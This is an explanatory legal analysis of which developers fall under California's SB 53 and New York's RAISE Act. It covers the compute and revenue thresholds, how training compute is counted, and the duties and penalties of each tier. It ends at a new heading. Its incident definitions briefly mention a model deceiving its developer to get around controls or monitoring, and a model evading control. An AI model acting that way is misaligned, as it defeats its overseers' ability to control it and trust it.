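# Which AI developers beyond the leading labs fall under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

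## The two laws and what coverage requires

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) regulate the development of AI models trained with the most computing power. Both rely mainly on disclosure. A covered company must publish basic facts about each such model it releases and report serious incidents to the state. A covered company with high enough revenue must also publish and follow procedures for managing catastrophic risk. Neither law sets a safety standard that a model must meet before release.

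OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are the usual examples of covered companies. Whether the laws cover another company depends on how much computation went into its largest model and on its corporate group's annual revenue.

### Dates and status

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its formal name is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which law firms shorten to TFAIA. Two parts of the law bind developers. A chapter of the Business and Professions Code sets out their duties to publish and report, and a chapter of the Labor Code protects whistleblowers. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws.

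New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, but only after lawmakers had agreed to change it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Lawmakers made the agreed changes through a chapter amendment, a follow-up bill that revises a newly signed law. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, the amendment passed the second chamber on 11 March 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March.

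The amendment, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the December text and replaced it with a new one, much of it copied from California's law. It also moved the start date to 1 January 2027. The original would have taken effect ninety days after signature, and a superseded section on the state's website, New York State Senate's *Severability*, still gives the old date of 19 March 2026.

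Descriptions of RAISE from 2025 are therefore unreliable. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, a comparison of the versions by the law firm Cooley, lists the removed provisions: a ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a yearly independent audit, protections for employees who raise safety concerns, and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The December text also identified large developers by their spending on compute, while the current one uses revenue.

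### The two tiers and their duties

Under both laws, a foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. It is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations (single calculations on two numbers), including the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model is a frontier developer.

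Revenue then divides frontier developers into two tiers. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The rest, called smaller frontier developers here, have fewer duties. New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) matches California's wording almost exactly on all these points, so a company's tier should be the same in both states. However, RAISE applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

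The table lists what each tier must do. Developers send their California reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services and their New York reports to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services.

| Duty | Who owes it | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report | Every frontier developer | Publish no later than the deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Same |
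| Risk summaries within the transparency report | Large only | Publish at the same moment | Same |
| Critical safety incident report | Every frontier developer | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of determining, or having facts to support a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred |
| Disclosure of an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Every frontier developer | Within 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police | Same |
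| No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer | Yes | Yes |
| Frontier AI framework | Large only | Publish, follow and review yearly; publish material changes within 30 days | Same, with a more detailed description |
| Summaries of risk assessments on internal use | Large only | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that DIGIT accepts |
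| Whistleblower protection | Every frontier developer; an anonymous internal channel for large ones only | Yes | None in RAISE |
| Registration | Large only | None | File a disclosure statement and renew it at least every two years |
| Share of the state's costs | Large only | None | Pay a pro rata assessment |

A smaller frontier developer has little paperwork. The basic transparency report gives the company's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Both laws accept this information as part of a model card, the document developers commonly publish to describe a model when they release it. Developers in either tier may redact trade secrets and material that bears on cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow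 and keep the unredacted version for five years.

A large frontier developer has considerably more duties, and nearly all of them concern catastrophic risk. Both laws define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading its developer's or user's control, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. The frontier AI framework describes how the company sets thresholds for such capabilities, what it does when a model reaches them, how it uses outside assessors, how it secures unreleased model weights (the trained parameters) and how it manages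 the risks of using its own models internally. A large developer that departs from its published framework breaks the law even if no harm follows.

The duties also begin at different times. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts the training run, but it must publish a transparency report only when it deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party for something other than development or evaluation. A company that trains a model above the threshold and keeps it in-house therefore does not have to publish one. It must still report incidents and, if it is large, publish a framework and submit summaries of its internal-use assessments. New York's current guidance requires those summaries within 30 days after the end of each quarter, according to a guide in the National Law Review.

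Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm: death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, death or injury from a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth, which doesn't require anyone to have been hurt, is probably the kind a smaller company is most likely to face. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Section 1422 of New York's statute applies the 72-hour deadline to every frontier developer, although a summary by the law firm Davis Polk applies it to large developers.

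New York's main addition is registration. Section 1428 (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026) bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. DIGIT will publish a list of the developers that have filed. A privately held company must name everyone who beneficially owns 5 percent or more of it, or did in the preceding five years. A company with a publicly traded parent need only name holders of 50 percent or more.

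Registrants also pay for the office that oversees them. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* reported that the state has budgeted $10.4 million to implement RAISE. If ten companies split the full amount equally, each would owe about $1 million. But the statute does not define the basis for the pro rata shares, and the number of registrants is not yet known.

### Penalties, and the gap for smaller developers

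The penalty clauses are narrower than the duties. Section 22757.15 of SB 53 applies to "a large frontier developer" that does not publish or send a required document, breaks the ban on false statements, leaves an incident unreported or departs from its own framework. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. Section 1427 of RAISE, in New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), penalizes the same four failures by the same class of company, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For any large frontier developer, $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of annual group revenue.

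Neither section mentions other frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer could violate both laws by releasing a model without a transparency report and failing to report an incident, yet face no civil penalty under either. This looks deliberate, at least in California. In SB 53's findings, the legislature refers to "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" and adds that these companies' models may require further legislation later.

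New York's one other penalty is in section 1428, which allows DIGIT, after notice and a hearing, to charge $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement, plus any assessment owed. The clause applies to "any person" who operates a "large frontier model", a term the statute never defines. Since only large frontier developers have to file the statement, the sensible reading is that only they can incur the charge.

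The strongest tool against a smaller frontier developer is Section 1107.1 of California's Labor Code, which applies to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. It protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not retaliate against them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. It also may not use contracts that would prevent such reports, and it must notify these employees of their rights. The danger need not come from a frontier model, because this chapter defines catastrophic risk by reference to foundation models of any size.

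An employee can enforce these rights in court without waiting for the attorney general. Once the employee shows that the protected report probably contributed to the company's action, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. A court can order the company to stop while the case is pending, and a successful employee can recover legal fees. But the employee sues over retaliation or a gagging contract, and winning does not penalise the company for the missing transparency report that prompted the complaint. The section does make it more likely that the state hears about the omission.

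RAISE has no equivalent, and section 1427 creates no private right to sue. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has nonetheless invited workers at AI companies to file confidential complaints through a secure portal. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* lists the powers her office is considering besides RAISE: the state's data-security law (the SHIELD Act), the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and its general civil authority. None of these depends on a company's training compute or the $500 million threshold.

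Both statutes leave such powers intact, since each adds its duties to those under other law and preserves existing remedies. A smaller frontier developer that misleads the public about its model's safety could therefore face an ordinary consumer-protection suit. It is less certain that a court would let a state use general law to punish a developer merely for failing to file, when the legislature chose to penalise that failure only in large companies. DIGIT could also add new duties. Section 1429 lets it consider further reporting and publication requirements and does not limit them to large frontier developers.

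### Who enforces the laws

Only California's attorney general can sue for SB 53's civil penalties. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports and internal-use summaries but cannot impose fines under the act.

In New York, DIGIT handles registration, incident reports and the charges for missing filings, while the attorney general brings the civil suits. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large frontier developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. On 17 November, James announced a dedicated team for the civil suits, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), its incoming head is Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, and hiring was still under way. Crowell & Moring's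 *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) lists data privacy, digital scams, cybersecurity and online safety among the unit's other priorities.

RAISE cannot be enforced until it takes effect. State attorneys general have already sued AI companies, but mostly under older law. Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) describes suits by numerous states over harmful chatbot conversations, and a few actions, filed or under consideration, over AI agents that intruded into other companies' websites. The attorneys general generally relied on broad consumer-protection statutes, which are also the most likely basis for a case against a smaller frontier developer. The Office of Emergency Services will publish the first official figures on SB 53 incidents in its yearly anonymised reports, which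 begin on 1 January 2027.

Illinois has since adopted a third such law, SB 315, with the same compute and revenue thresholds, according to a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and from 1 January 2028 it will require every large frontier developer to publish a framework and commission a yearly independent audit of its compliance.

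## Counting training compute against the 10^26 line

AGORA's copy of SB 53 and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* both define a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass 10^26 operations. The definitions do not explain how to count operations, and the choice of method can decide whether the law applies when a model's count is close to 10^26.

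### The wording of the test

"Has trained" in SB 53 has no time limit, so a company that trained a model above the line in 2025 became a frontier developer in California on the day the law took effect, even if it never trains another. "Initiated the training of" also covers companies partway through a run, and Davis Wright Tremaine read New York's definition the same way.

Both statutes are best read as covering a company from the first day of a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. The wording leaves some doubt, because both define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, which is not yet true of an unfinished model. On a strict reading, a company in the middle of its first large run would have no frontier model and so would not be a frontier developer. But that would make the words "initiated" and "intends to use" redundant, and courts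 generally avoid readings that do this to part of a statute. Suppose that on 1 February 2027 a start-up with 10,000 chips begins a run intended to exceed 10^26 operations. At a typical speed it would not reach that total until late December, and it might never release the model. It would still be a frontier developer from February, and California's whistleblower rules would apply to it.

Neither statute defines "initiated". Buying chips is surely too early to count, and small test runs to choose settings probably are too. The clearest starting point is the first step of the run whose results the company means to keep.

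Before a developer crosses the line, coverage depends on its plans. A developer that intends to stop at 6 × 10^25 operations is not covered when it starts training. If it then decides to add 5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, it becomes covered, probably when it begins training under the larger plan and certainly when the total passes 10^26. It is less clear whether a company is still covered if it sets out to cross the line and gives up halfway. It did initiate the training, but "intends" is in the present tense, so the company could argue that its coverage ended when it dropped the plan. Most of the evidence of a company's plans (budgets, chip reservations, the settings of the run) is held by the company itself.

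The count is cumulative, covering the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications the developer applies" to an earlier foundation model. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts it to favour the attempts that score well. A company could release a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and then update it twice, using 1.5 × 10^25 each time. The second update would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26, and the company would need a transparency report to deploy the updated model.

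Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) summarises this rule but omits the words "the developer applies", which mean that a customer's fine-tuning does not raise the original developer's total. It is harder to say whether a developer that builds on another company's base model must count the compute used to train that model.

New York also defines "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", so two companies that shared a training run might together count as one frontier developer there. SB 53's list of definitions does not include "person".

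### Two ways to estimate training compute

One method starts from the hardware. The European Commission (2025) set it out in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which interpret the EU's AI Act:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is training compute, N is the number of chips, L is the length of the run in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U is utilisation, the share of that peak the chips achieve. Utilisation is below 100 percent because chips spend part of a run waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents how that research group calculates the compute used to train AI models, gives 30 to 50 percent as typical utilisation for large runs.

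Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). At 35 percent utilisation, it performs 3.5 × 10^14 operations a second, or 1.26 × 10^18 an hour. At that rate, reaching 10^26 operations takes about 79 million chip-hours, which is 33 days on 100,000 chips or 331 days on 10,000. The table gives results under other assumptions.

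| Peak speed (operations a second) | Utilisation | Chip-hours to reach 10^26 | Days on 10,000 chips | Days on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 30% | 93 million | 386 | 39 |
| 10^15 | 35% | 79 million | 331 | 33 |
| 10^15 | 50% | 56 million | 231 | 23 |
| 2 × 10^15 | 35% | 40 million | 165 | 17 |

The last row is roughly an H100 working with 8-bit numbers, which take up less space than 16-bit numbers and double the chip's peak speed. The real gain may be smaller. A chip running at 25 percent of its 8-bit peak does the same amount of work as one running at 50 percent of its 16-bit peak, and Epoch AI allows for either in its estimate of what large runs achieve.

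The other method starts from the model's architecture. For most language models,

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, counting repeats. The 6 comes from the two passes that a model makes over each token. In the forward pass it computes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. In the backward pass it works out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four. The European Commission applies the formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens and gets 7.5 × 10^22 operations, about 1,300 times below the American line. A model with 400 billion parameters would reach the line after about 42 trillion tokens.

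Many large models now use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. For these models, P should be the number of active parameters, because using the total can greatly overstate compute. For example, a model with 1 trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, that is trained on 30 trillion tokens uses an estimated 9 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the threshold. Using the total parameter count would raise the estimate to 1.8 × 10^26, well above the threshold. The formula also leaves out work that grows with the length of text the model reads at once, so it underestimates compute for training on very long documents.

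Epoch AI prefers the architecture method where the details are available, because the hardware method usually requires a guess about utilisation, though a developer can get that figure from its own logs. The European Commission accepts any method that the company believes is accurate to within 30 percent, provided that it documents its assumptions. Under that standard, a company could report 8 × 10^25 when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^26. The American statutes mention no margin of error, so a company whose estimate is that close to the line cannot assume that an honest underestimate would exempt it.

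### What goes into the total

The European Commission's annex and the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, give counting principles that help with questions the statutes leave open. Neither binds California or New York. The EU rules were written for a different law, with a threshold of 10^25 operations, and the Forum's members have an interest in a low count. The two documents mostly agree where they overlap.

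| Type of compute | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Low-precision operations | Count like any others | Count like any others |
| Repeated calculations that save memory | Leave out | Leave out |
| Exploratory research and discarded versions | Leave out if only people learn from it | Leave out discarded versions |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Count, including rejected samples | No rule |
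| Generating synthetic data that is public | Leave out | No rule |
| Training a separate reward model | Leave out | No rule |

**Low-precision arithmetic** is the easiest question because the statutes refer to "integer or floating-point operations" without any weighting. A developer would have no statutory support for counting an 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one, which would halve the count for a model trained entirely in 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI also counts every operation equally. It specifies, as the statutes do not, that a multiplication and an addition that a chip performs in a single step count as two operations. Chip makers quote their speeds on the same basis. Counting the pair as one would halve every estimate, but it would make the legal count inconsistent with nearly every published figure.

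**Repeated calculations** make a smaller difference. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. The forward pass accounts for a third of the total, so repeating all of it adds about a third. A count of every operation the chips performed includes this extra work but the architecture formula doesn't, so a model between 7.5 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations by the formula could exceed 10^26 by the full count. The ordinary meaning of computing power "used" to train a model seems to include the repeats. The argument for excluding them is that they don't improve the model's capabilities, which are the reason for having a threshold.

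**Failed and exploratory runs** could change the count much more. Epoch AI says that development also includes experiments at various scales and models that the company never releases, and that it costs far more in full than the final run alone. If the final run used a quarter of the total compute, counting everything would bring a run of only 2.5 × 10^25 operations up to the line. The statutory text suggests that experiments that leave nothing in the final model don't count, because it refers only to "the original training run", in the singular, and to modifications of a preceding model.

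However, if a company starts a run intending to pass 10^26 and then abandons it, the company may have been a frontier developer while the run lasted, even though none of that compute counts towards the next model.

Under the European Commission's approach, the total for a merged model would include the training behind each model that went into it. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 9 × 10^25 operations and makes two specialised versions, using another 6 × 10^24 on each. Each version has a total of 9.6 × 10^25, which is below the line. Merging their parameters into one model would bring the total to 1.02 × 10^26, with the base training counted once. By contrast, the Frontier Model Forum would not add together the compute of models that only work side by side in one product, such as a chatbot and a separate safety filter.

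**Synthetic data** is text or other material that a model generates for use in training. Generating it takes only the forward pass, about two operations per active parameter for each token. A model with 100 billion active parameters would use 2 × 10^24 operations to generate 10 trillion tokens, or 2 percent of the threshold. The total rises quickly if the developer discards much of the output. In an example from the European Commission, a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and the Commission counts the compute for all 100. At that rate, 10 trillion usable tokens would take 2 × 10^25 operations, or 20 percent of the threshold.

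In a 2025 essay with writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI put synthetic data at about 25 percent of the pre-training (initial training on broad data) budget of Microsoft's phi-4, and called the model a relatively extreme case. If generating data added a quarter to the count, any model above 8 × 10^25 operations on training alone would cross the 10^26 line.

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act mentions synthetic data, but a recital of the EU's AI Act does. This difference is a reason to leave the compute used to generate it out of the total in California and New York. But the two statutes only list what the total "shall include", so a regulator could argue that the list is not complete. A developer near the 10^26 line would be unwise to rely on the omission.

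### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is in the statutory list, so the only doubt is how much of its computation to count. The developer has the model generate many answers to each task, scores them, and updates the parameters using some or all of them. Most of the computation can go into generating the answers. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the developer trains on every token once, generation takes a third as much computation as the updates. If it trains on one token in ten, generation takes more than three times as much.

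Counting the compute used to generate tokens during reinforcement learning could easily decide a borderline case. For example, a model might use 7 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 10^25 for reinforcement-learning updates, a total of 8 × 10^25. If the developer trained on one generated token in ten, generation used another 3.3 × 10^25, which brings the total to 1.13 × 10^26, above the 10^26 line.

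The statutes are better read as including the compute used to generate answers during reinforcement learning. They refer to "computing for" reinforcement learning, which a developer cannot do without generating answers to score. The European Commission's guidance does not address this point specifically, but it leads to the same result because it includes the forward passes that produce private training data, even data the developer discards. It is less clear whether compute for scoring the answers counts. Developers often train a separate reward model to judge the answers, and the Commission excludes the compute used to train it. Running the reward model during the main model's training looks more like part of the process the statutes describe.

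During reinforcement learning, models generate text one token at a time, which usually keeps chips less busy than pre-training does. A company using the hardware method would probably overstate its total compute if it applied 35 percent utilisation to all of its reinforcement-learning chip-hours.

These questions matter more as reinforcement learning takes a larger share of training. When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute, according to Epoch AI's essay. By 2025 the compute for reasoning training, which relies heavily on reinforcement learning, was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months, compared with four to five times a year for pre-training. According to the essay, reasoning training could soon account for most of the training compute in frontier models. Growth at that rate can't last, because a company's total supply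 of chips eventually limits it, but even a short period of such growth can change the count. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, already used about a fifth as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.

When reinforcement learning is a small share of training compute, counting the generated answers makes little difference. Suppose again that a developer trains on one in ten of the tokens it generates. Counting generation raises the total by about 17 percent if reinforcement learning updates were 5 percent of it, and by 167 percent if they were half. Outsiders can often estimate compute only from parameters and pre-training data, and such an estimate would miss both the updates and the generation.

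A larger share of compute for reinforcement learning also makes coverage harder to predict at the start of a run. A company usually fixes the size of its pre-training run in advance, but it can continue reinforcement learning for as long as the model keeps improving. It may therefore pass 10^26 operations months after release without having intended to, and with no new pre-training run to alert its lawyers. A company can catch this by keeping a running total of training compute for each model and checking it before every update.

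### The cost of a run and the number of models over the line

According to a statement quoted in the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53, companies at this level spend "hundreds of millions of dollars" to train their most advanced models. The computation for a single run at the threshold can cost less. Epoch AI put the price of an H100 at $24,000 to $48,000, including its share of servers and networking, and assumed that the hardware loses 36 percent of its value each year. On those figures, 79 million chip-hours use up roughly $80 million to $160 million of hardware value, not counting electricity, staff and experiments.

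Those prices date from mid-2023. Epoch AI projected that computation per dollar would grow by a factor of about 1.3 a year. If it has, the hardware for a run at the threshold now costs less than half as much, roughly $30 million to $65 million. This is an estimate from older prices, and a company that rents scarce chips at short notice could pay far more. Even so, the cost of the final run alone no longer prevents a well-funded start-up from reaching the threshold.

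The number of models above the line should therefore grow quickly. In a projection published in May 2025, Epoch AI used trends in spending, chip performance and training duration to estimate the largest run in each future year. It then used the historical spread of model sizes to estimate how many other models would pass a given threshold. The first model above 10^26 operations in its data was xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025.

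| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative: spending levels off and few companies stay near the frontier | About 10 | 61 |
| Median: past trends continue | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: spending accelerates and spreads to more companies | About 80 | 528 |

These are cumulative counts of models, and the number of frontier developers will be much smaller because the leading labs each train several. The projection leaves out models that never became public and models that Epoch AI does not consider notable. It treats a base model and all the versions trained from it as one, so it would miss a model that crossed the line only through later reinforcement learning. For the next year or so, the projected count depends mainly on how many companies train models close in size to the largest. By 2030, Epoch AI expects 10^26 operations to be about average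 for a notable model.

By then, a fixed line would cover many companies well behind the frontier, which the California legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and annually after that, and must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify it. But the department can only recommend changes. The statement in the legislative analysis describes a version of the bill that would have let the attorney general adjust its scope. Under the enacted text, the line stays at 10^26 until the legislature changes it.

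## The revenue line, affiliates and the split between large and small

The $500 million revenue line separates large frontier developers from smaller ones. Lawmakers in both states started with other tests and adopted the revenue line late.

### From training cost to company revenue

California's first attempt was SB 1047, a 2024 bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Newsom vetoed it, objecting that a law aimed only at "the most expensive and large-scale models" could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He then convened an expert panel, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report in June 2025.

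Wiener's next bill, SB 53, gained its safety provisions in July 2025 and at first had only a compute threshold. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) noted that SB 1047 and New York's bill had a dollar threshold as well. On 16 July the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added one, limiting SB 53 to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue. Its analysis for that day's hearing, *SB 53* (2025), gives the reasons. The working group had called compute an imperfect measure that worked best as a first filter, and the committee wanted "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". The committee took the $100 million figure from a transparency proposal that Anthropic had published nine days earlier.

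Under that version, a developer with less revenue had no duties. The Assembly amended the bill again on 2 and 5 September, according to FastDemocracy, a bill tracker. The final round raised the revenue line to $500 million but also created the lower tier. A frontier developer with $50 million in revenue therefore went from no duties to the basic ones, while one with $300 million went from the full duties to the basic ones. In a second analysis that September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the higher figure among several changes made "to address opposition concerns", but gave no calculation for it.

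Under the RAISE Act as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, a large developer was one that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million on frontier models in total. The $5 million figure mattered mainly for models distilled from larger ones. The 2026 amendment replaced these spending tests with California's revenue line, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. A Michigan bill described in Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* also uses spending tests. It has no compute threshold and covers any company that spent $100 million in the past year and $5 million on one model.

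| Version | Financial test, in addition to 10^26 operations | Developer below the financial line |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Model cost more than $100 million to train | Not covered |
| SB 53, early July 2025 | None | Not applicable |
| SB 53, mid-July 2025 | More than $100 million in annual revenue | Not covered |
| RAISE, June 2025 | More than $5 million on one model and $100 million in total | Not covered |
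| SB 53 as enacted, and RAISE as amended | More than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates | Basic duties only |

Using revenue instead of training cost as the test changes which companies have the heavier duties. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would both have applied in full to a start-up that spends $400 million on training and earns $50 million a year, but it is now a smaller frontier developer. Neither of the older tests would have covered a supermarket chain with $10 billion in sales whose only large run just passed 10^26 operations and cost $60 million. That chain is now a large frontier developer.

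### Objections to a line based on company size

Business groups were among the strongest advocates of covering small companies. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet argued jointly that SB 53 should apply according to a model's risk, not its developer's size. They cited DeepSeek, a comparatively small Chinese company that built a highly capable model. In their letter, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced, they described the September bill as reaching only companies with at least $500 million in revenue, which overlooks the lower tier. Their objection still holds for frameworks and penalties, because smaller developers are exempt from both however dangerous their models are.

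The governor's own expert working group supported the groups' position. It had warned that company-level thresholds can miss small firms with influential models while catching "massive, established companies in other industries" that are merely exploring AI. The committee therefore relied on the working group's doubts about compute to add a kind of test that the working group had advised against in the same report.

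Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, gave Airbnb as an example of an established company that the law might catch by accident. Airbnb makes extensive use of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tuned one of them, it might become a frontier developer, but only if the law counts the compute used to train the original model, which is unsettled. Its lodging revenue would then put it in the upper tier, as a large frontier developer.

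The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, wanted the law to consider a model's capabilities and uses. In its letter, quoted in California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), it objected to a "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold" that SB 53 did not contain. Its complaint that the cost of computing keeps changing would have been fair against SB 1047. At the hardware prices estimated earlier, a run at 10^26 operations now costs well under $100 million, so SB 1047 would already miss some models above its compute threshold. A capability test would track danger more closely, but nobody knows a model's capabilities before training it, so a developer could not tell at the start of a run whether it had to protect whistleblowers or report incidents.

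Anthropic backed the bill and approved of lighter treatment for smaller companies, which it considered less likely to build powerful models. The bill's sponsors went further and said it "would impose no burden on smaller companies". This is not quite true of the final text, because a small company above the compute threshold must still publish a transparency report and report incidents.

The most serious weakness of the revenue line, which neither side pressed, is that revenue is a poor measure of resources for a company funded mainly by investors. A laboratory could raise $5 billion, spend most of it on chips, sell almost nothing, and stay in the lower tier for years.

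### What counts as revenue

Both statutes refer to "annual gross revenues in excess of" $500 million "in the preceding calendar year", so a company with exactly $500 million does not meet the test. Gross means before costs, so a company that loses money can still count as large. The definition does not limit revenue to AI or to sales in California or New York, so it can come from any business in any country. Money from selling shares or borrowing is not revenue in ordinary accounting.

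Revenue is counted over a calendar year, although Steptoe, a law firm, describes the period as the preceding fiscal year. A company whose accounts run from July to June would have to add up its revenue from January to December, and it could be large on one basis but not on the other.

Annualised revenue, which AI companies often announce, doesn't count either. It is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. A company that earned $50 million in December might announce annualised revenue of $600 million after taking in only $420 million that year, and it would begin January as a smaller frontier developer.

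Neither statute defines gross revenues, which leaves open accounting questions such as whether sales between companies in the same group count. Suppose a parent earns $280 million and its AI subsidiary earns $240 million, of which $60 million comes from the parent. Adding the two figures gives $520 million, but consolidated accounts, which leave out internal sales, would show $460 million. The word "collectively" fits the consolidated figure better, since the group received only that much from outside. A company this close to the threshold would still be wise to ask the regulator before relying on that reading.

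### One start-up over three years

An invented start-up, Larkfield, illustrates the timing. It raises $3 billion and becomes a frontier developer in March 2027, when it begins its first training run above 10^26 operations. Its revenue is $20 million in 2026, $180 million in 2027 and $420 million in 2028. On 1 May 2029 a supermarket group with $30 billion in annual sales buys the whole company.

| Period | Revenue that counts | Tier |
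|---|---|---|
| March to December 2027 | $20 million (2026) | Smaller |
| 2028 | $180 million (2027) | Smaller |
| January to April 2029 | $420 million (2028) | Smaller |
| From 1 May 2029 | About $30.4 billion (2028, with the buyer's group) | Large, on the better reading |
| From 1 January 2030 | Larkfield's and the group's 2029 revenue | Large |

The $3 billion never counts toward the $500 million revenue line, and Larkfield's revenue growth during a year doesn't count until the following January. If its revenue passed $500 million in October, it would have about three months to prepare before the heavier duties began.

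The purchase is harder to classify because the statutes don't specify when two companies must be affiliates. One reading adds up last year's revenue for Larkfield's current affiliates, which makes Larkfield large on the day the sale closes. The other relies on the past tense in "had annual gross revenues" and counts only companies that were affiliates during the preceding year, which would keep Larkfield in the lower tier until January 2030. The first reading is better because the statutes define an affiliate in the present tense, and California's law states elsewhere that the upper tier should apply to "well-resourced" developers, which Larkfield becomes as soon as it has a rich owner.

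Neither law gives a new large developer a grace period. On the first reading, Larkfield would need a published framework on 1 May. It would also need a current disclosure statement to keep developing, deploying or operating its model in New York. The lawyers handling the sale would have to prepare both in advance.

The same question arises in reverse when a large group sells its AI subsidiary to independent owners. The subsidiary can drop into the lower tier on the day of the sale if the revenue test counts current affiliates, but it stays in the upper tier until at least the end of the year if the test counts last year's affiliates.

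### When an investor, parent or partner has control

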